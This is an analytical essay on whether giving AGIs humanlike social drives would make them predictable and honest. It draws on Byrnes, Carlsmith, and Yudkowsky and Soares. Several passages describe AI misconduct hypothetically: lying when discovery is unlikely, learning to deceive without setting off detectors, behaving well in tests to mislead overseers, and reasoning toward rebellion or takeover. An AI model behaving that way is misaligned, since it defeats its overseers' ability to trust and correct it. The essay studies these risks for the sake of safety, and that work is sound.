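Expecting an AGI to be malevolent can also be false familiarity. joaolkf notes that some people who imagine being a superintelligent AI conclude that it must be malevolent. A supervisor who expects the coating AGI to resent its unpaid work is making the same mistake as one who expects it to feel guilty, because resentment also depends on human drives. Expecting resentment makes more sense with a language model. Marks and colleagues warn that a model might portray the Assistant as resenting mistreatment and sabotaging its developers, because a human character might do so. A brain-like AGI without the drives behind resentment could still resist its supervisor, but the supervisor would have to look for the reason in what the AGI stood to gain.

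### Remedies and their limits

**Reading the reward function.** Before trusting a prediction that depends on guilt, the supervisor could check whether anything in the AGI's reward function would produce it. This would catch the simplest cases of false familiarity, but the code doesn't show what the AGI has learned to want. If the robot in Byrnes's example could see its owner press the reward button, Byrnes would expect the robot to want someone to press it, and eventually to grab the button. The reward is the same when the owner presses the button secretly, so the supervisor would also need to know what the AGI had experienced.

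Before a test, the supervisor could write down how likely an AGI with guilt and an AGI without it would each be to act in a particular way. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, as they are for an apology, the supervisor should decide in advance to give the result little weight. This would prevent them from treating a year of apologies as strong evidence of guilt. It would also guard against false strangeness, because predictions shared by both versions should hold whether or not the AGI feels guilt.

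The probabilities would still be guesses, and the supervisor might not think of everything that an AGI without guilt could do. It would help if someone else wrote the second prediction and had the job of finding the dishonest plan that would benefit the AGI most. The most informative tests would also be the most dangerous, because they would give the AGI a real chance to gain by cheating. A harmless imitation of that chance would be safer, but the AGI might recognise that it was fake.

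Marks and colleagues are fairly hopeful about inspecting the internal states of language models. These models reuse concepts they learned from human text, so developers can use examples of human deception to find the matching activity inside a model. Anthropic monitors for traits such as deception before it releases new models. Marks and colleagues add that concepts from human text may be the easiest for current methods to find, so researchers could overlook less familiar ones.

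Researchers would have more work to do before they could label the concepts in a brain-like AGI that had learned from its own experience. Finding a concept of guilt would also be weak evidence that the AGI felt guilty, because an AGI that apologises because people expect guilt needs to represent guilt to do this well. A detector might respond in the same way whether the AGI felt guilty or was working out how a guilty person would sound.

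Changing an AGI's internal state could be more informative than reading it. Researchers have made language models more secretive or sarcastic by strengthening the activity that represents those traits. In an AGI, they could try suppressing the activity that represents someone discovering its mistake, and see whether it still reports the mistake. This might show whether the AGI is honest even when it doesn't expect to be found out, which is hard to learn from outside.

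Overseers would have to find every way the AGI represents discovery, and changing all of these representations might make it behave unlike its normal self. They would also need to be careful about using the results in training. If they punished the AGI whenever a detector found signs of deception, it might learn to deceive people without setting off the detector.

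## Whether humanlike drives would make an AGI predictable, and whether they are needed

An overseer would have less to correct for if designers gave the AGI the drives it lacked. Suppose the company rebuilds its coating AGI with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, the drives that Byrnes thinks make people care about others' feelings and good opinion. The AGI again discovers that it has recommended one of the worst coatings. Its supervisor can now reasonably expect something like shame and an urge to admit the mistake. But sympathy could discourage the AGI from admitting it, because the news will upset the supervisor. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that sympathy can lead people to make someone feel better now but leave them worse off later. The supervisor knows from experience how human colleagues usually resolve this conflict, but the AGI might resolve it differently even with the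 same two drives.

### The same drives in a different life

Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that drives copied from people may not produce human behaviour in a machine without a human body, culture or pace of life. Raising the AGI like a child would not remove the difference. In a written discussion with Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky gives the analogy of an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. The animal needs to inherit both a sensor for cold and a response to it, so another species in the same weather may grow no extra fur. An AGI with Approval Reward could respond to a parent's praise. But Byrnes thinks play, love and loneliness depend on other brain circuits, so the AGI might not respond as a child would to a playmate or an empty house.

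Culture also affects what triggers a drive. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East until this gradually changed between about 1300 and 800 BC. Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, people with the same inherited drives as ours had social feelings that few people today would predict.

The AGI's thinking speed could also matter. Byrnes imagines an AGI that thinks a hundred times as fast as he does, so a weekend would give it the equivalent of 200 days of thought without anyone's real approval or disapproval. A reader of *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a related essay by Byrnes, worried that nothing will correct imagined approval if it drifts from what is good. After a weekend, the supervisor should perhaps think of the AGI as a colleague who has spent most of a year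 alone.

The same reader suggested that some people may do good partly because of their limits, such as limited intelligence. Developers couldn't count on those limits in an AGI, because someone could copy the design and remove them.

### Whom it would care about

Human sympathy reliably includes family members and excludes bacteria, but people differ on the cases in between. Some care about flies, and someone who has always seen bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post. Designers therefore have no fixed list of what humans sympathize with to copy. An AGI whose sympathy excluded people would be indifferent to them, while one that sympathized with teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed.

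Byrnes gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about this problem, though he doesn't present them as a debate, as he does for the next two problems. One reason for optimism is that designers could choose what triggers the AGI's sympathy and whose approval it wants, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire.

However, people often fail to sympathise with someone they know is human. They may not pay attention, see the person as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. Since Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason to look away, a stronger drive might make the problem worse. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares this to a park visitor who might pick up a single piece of litter that spoils the view, but will go elsewhere if there is a dumpster's worth.

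Human intuition should be fairly good at anticipating these evasions, because people use them too. It would be worse at judging whom the AGI cares about. Byrnes would tune the AGI to care about people but not animals. He considers this an improvement and expects people to ask the AGI to treat animals well. But it would make the AGI harder to understand, because an overseer who saw it ignore an injured dog might wrongly conclude that it had no sympathy for anyone.

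### Honesty when nobody could find out

Byrnes's pessimist suspects that people are honest because getting caught always seems at least slightly possible. In the earlier calculation, a lie earned the machine 1 − 10*p* points on average, where *p* is the chance of discovery, and shame at the thought of deceiving someone took off another 2. Suppose the pessimist is right and the shame shrinks with the chance of discovery, so that it takes off 20*p* points instead of 2. The table shows the average reward for lying in each case.

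| Chance of discovery | Fixed shame | Shame that shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | −2 |
| 5% | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1% | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| 0% | −1 | +1 |

Both machines are honest when the chance of being caught is 5 or 10 per cent, but the machine with shrinking shame starts to lie when the chance falls below one in thirty. People rarely have no chance at all of being caught, so we may not be able to tell from ordinary experience of human honesty which kind of shame people have.

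The optimist replies that Byrnes's own feelings suggest he mainly protects his picture of himself as honest and correct. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he's right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even if he knows they will think less of him for it.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”* gives a mechanism for this. Alex admires Hugh, who loves honesty. Tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest would please Hugh later, but Alex dislikes the plan now because Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Byrnes concedes that other considerations could still outweigh this dislike. He also says that some people act on their self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even when those they care about most will despise them for it. A few such people are enough to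 show that a brain can work this way, but not how often it does.

The pessimist replies that pride needs real encounters to sustain it, since people start to behave erratically or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is one contestable example, and Lee still depended on other people in ways that a superintelligence might not. The optimist also hopes that engineers could change whatever makes real encounters necessary.

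The pessimist doubts this. If the AGI's reactions to dishonesty keep changing with feedback, the AGI will eventually meet new situations where the feedback rewards the wrong thing. If the reactions stop changing, they may lose their original meaning as the AGI learns to see the world differently.

Byrnes concludes that honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. An AGI that learned honesty by seeking Hugh's approval would probably learn to *seem* honest, because every success involved Hugh's approval and only some involved honesty. Byrnes prefers a route that starts with a dislike of being confused. An agent that enjoys understanding things comes to admire others who pursue the truth, and then takes pride in being like them. He explains his own scrupulousness this way but is unsure of the details. Two AGIs that had taken these different routes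 could behave identically for years, so an overseer would need to know how each had learned to tell them apart.

### Good outcomes and good conduct

Byrnes's pessimist also fears that the AGI's wish for people to feel good will eventually outweigh its wish to be admirable. An AGI that respected social norms might still gradually change those norms, perhaps without intending to, until people accepted constant drugged bliss.

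Suppose the AGI refuses any change that departs from current norms by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. It would accept fifty successive changes of 2 points each, which could take society from one end of the scale to the other. If it instead compared every change with the norms it started with, it would refuse the second one. But an AGI that had started with the norms of 1750 and used this rule would have resisted the abolition of slavery.

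The optimist thinks an AGI that cared about its conduct would notice the pattern and object to it. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful AGI could plan ahead. The pessimist replies that this is inconsistent, because the optimist had called pride safe on the grounds that it doesn't aim at distant outcomes. The optimist answers that an agent can care about its whole life story, including both how it acts now and what future it helps to bring about.

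The optimist also argues that sympathy of some intermediate strength should do some good without overriding everything else. An AGI with extremely strong sympathy would force happiness on everyone, while extremely weak sympathy would have no effect. The pessimist mostly accepts this but says it doesn't help unless someone knows how strong to make the drive. Byrnes now thinks the problem is solvable in principle, though he still regards it as a real way for the plan to fail.

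People can't find the right strengths for an AGI's drives by introspection, because they have never felt their own drives at other strengths. The right strengths might also change as the AGI gained power, as the right altruism weight did in Cannell's scheme.

Approval Reward could also make the AGI's long-term goals harder to predict. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes says that an AGI with this drive should change its desires greatly when it reflects, as people do, or even more than people do, because it would have more ways to alter itself. He expects an AGI without the drive mostly to keep the desires it has. Approval Reward might therefore make an AGI easier for its supervisor to predict over the next few days but harder to predict over ten years.

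Designers could try to lock in some values, such as the belief that torture is bad. Byrnes thinks this could prevent moral growth and make the AGI brittle. But he also thinks that without locked-in values, nobody could work out what the AGI would eventually want. He leans towards leaving values open to change, as they are in human societies, and relying on the AGI's foresight to protect the values it considers important.

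### Leaving out spite and provocation

Byrnes would probably leave out spite and provocation, the enemy versions of the two drives. A programmer could do this by fixing the AGI's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend".

If the AGI had no spite, an overseer could stop worrying that it would be cruel for cruelty's sake. It could still oppose a bully, because it would sympathise with the victim and could plan how to help. It would be less likely to punish someone who broke a rule without harming anyone, since Byrnes traces such punishment to treating the offender as an enemy. Someone who expected the AGI to be indignant about cheating might find that it cared only when the cheating hurt somebody.

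Removing provocation should make the AGI less likely to start quarrels, but it would also remove a familiar warning, since people often learn that they have gone too far when someone gets angry. This AGI might stop cooperating without showing anger first. It might also be easy to exploit, because anyone who convincingly faked distress would get a friend's sympathy.

Leaving out emotions such as spite and jealousy could have less obvious effects. Byrnes's proposed circuit detects other people's feelings by briefly activating the observer's own, so an AGI that could not feel spite might misread spiteful people. He suggests that designers may have to include such emotions at very low levels, or only during training, or find another way for the AGI to recognise them. He has wondered whether the human sense of fairness comes from the same reactions as jealousy. If it does, an AGI built without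 jealousy might not mind unfairness.

### Why Byrnes would still start from people

Despite these problems, Byrnes sees an advantage in giving an AGI humanlike drives, because designers could use human experience to think of ways it might fail. They would have no such experience to draw on for a motive that no animal has ever had. Many of his own worries come from things people have done, such as dehumanising strangers, behaving badly when they had unchecked power, and lobotomising patients in the hope of relieving their unhappiness.

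Designers can use human experience to decide what to test for, even if they can't use it to predict what the AGI will do. Power corrupts many people, so designers have a reason to test for corruption, but they can't infer from this whether the AGI would resist it.

Byrnes's favourite plan is to build an AGI that, like him, loves working out the truth and tells people what it finds. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives look worse. He admits that he may favour it partly out of "comfort born of familiarity". An overseer could feel the same comfort and trust the AGI too much, so giving an AGI humanlike drives would not remove the risk of false familiarity.

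The human route to honesty is also so roundabout that, according to Byrnes, someone who knew about algorithms but not about people would never propose it. His pessimist doubts that such a mechanism would survive new technology and self-modification. His optimist takes its roundaboutness as a sign that there are other useful designs still to be found, and would be surprised if the best one copied biology.

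### Safe motives that no human has

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to work well in training. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who invented condoms. They think at least one of an AI's drives would probably be impossible to satisfy fully, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and build a world that people would consider worthless.

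In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, says he thinks AIs may well have alien motives. He also accepts that the result would be terrible if an AI optimised extremely hard for a slightly wrong long-term goal. But he argues that developers don't need to build such an AI, only one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power.

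Carlsmith uses "human-like" to mean built from human concepts. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would count if it understood paperclips as people do, even though nobody shares its goal. He also points out that even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would have a reason to take over to achieve them. So making an AGI's goals more human would not by itself make it leave people in charge.

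The motives Carlsmith considers most important apply to individual actions. An honest person refuses to tell a lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later, whereas an agent that wanted to minimise lying would tell the one lie. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat instructions as the honest person treats honesty, checking that each action follows them instead of trying to maximise obedience over time.

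Carlsmith thinks an AI with such motives could be safe even if the motives are somewhat strange. For example, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases. It could still be safe if the two also agree wherever a mistake would be dangerous. Similarly, an image classifier can reliably recognise new pictures of cats even though it misclassifies some carefully altered images that people classify correctly. Recognising cats requires a less exact concept than creating the most catlike image possible, and Carlsmith thinks refusing forbidden actions is more like recognising cats.

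How much the strangeness of an AGI's concepts matters depends on where they differ from human ones. If schmonesty counts jokes as lies, the coating AGI won't joke, which does little harm. If it permits silence about a mistake when nobody has asked, the AGI may pass every test in which the supervisor asks, then fail to report a mistake when the supervisor doesn't. Carlsmith accepts that alien concepts make such cases harder to predict.

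He also worries that an AI told to make money over ten years may find a harmful method that its rules don't mention, or decide that the profit is worth breaking a rule. He thinks it might also behave well in tests to mislead people. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AIs smarter than humans, and hopes that less powerful AIs can help people find a better option. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that resemblance to humans does matter for how AIs do philosophy.

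Byrnes and Carlsmith both hope for an AGI that refuses to lie even when lying would help it. They differ more on how to build one. Carlsmith is encouraged by language models, which mostly follow instructions and learned human concepts from text early in their training. Byrnes is considering an agent trained by reward, and the only way he knows to make it sincerely honest is through pride, which in people grows out of Approval Reward. If he is right, designers may need something like a human drive to produce a motive for honesty, even if the motive itself doesn't have to be humanlike to be safe. They wouldn't need such a drive if someone found another way to write the motive into a reward function.

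### Resemblance, tests and limits

| Source of predictability | What an overseer gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike drives | Guesses about situations nobody has tested | The AGI's life and power differ from a human's |
| Testing | Evidence about this particular machine | The real opportunity may differ from the tests |
| Limiting its aims and options | Fewer reasons and chances to cause harm | Useful work may require long-term aims |

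If an AGI refuses to lie in 3,000 independent tests without one failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it would lie less than once in 1,000 similar cases. But an AGI that made 100,000 such decisions a day could still lie up to 100 times a day. The tests also provide little evidence about how it would act in situations unlike them, where resemblance to people would be most useful if it were reliable.

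Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, because greater intelligence would give it new options. Carlsmith hopes developers can avoid such a large jump from training to new situations. They would make the AI more capable only while it had no chance to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and then gradually give it more freedom. This would be harder with a brain-like AGI that kept learning, because it would change after passing the tests. Developers could stop it from learning while it worked, but would then lose one of the main reasons for building it.

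An AGI with limited aims can be easier to predict. If it cares only about today's report, it has little to gain from a five-year plan. Carlsmith thinks such AIs could do a lot of useful work, including watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, but he expects people to want some AIs that pursue longer-term results, and he would also limit those AIs' opportunities to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that takeover would take a superintelligence almost no effort or risk, so even a slight wish for power would be enough to motivate it. If takeover is difficult, a dislike of breaking rules or a fear of failure could outweigh that wish.

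A reader of Byrnes's notes, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, proposed making AGIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a modest reward for cooperating to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied with a case in which an AGI must advise people on how to stop a rival superintelligence that would destroy them all. If it rebels, it has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the disaster and gaining control of everything. If it gives honest advice, it prevents the disaster only if people believe it, and gains much less. When people are less than 50 per cent likely to believe it, rebelling offers a better chance of survival and a bigger reward, so even a very cautious AGI would rebel.

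Overseers could combine these methods by using human experience to choose the tests. Isolation and power can change people, so overseers could leave a copy of the AGI alone for a simulated year, or put it in charge of a simulated company, and see whether it still reported its mistakes. This approach assumes only that human failures are a good place to start looking, not that the AGI would react as a person does.
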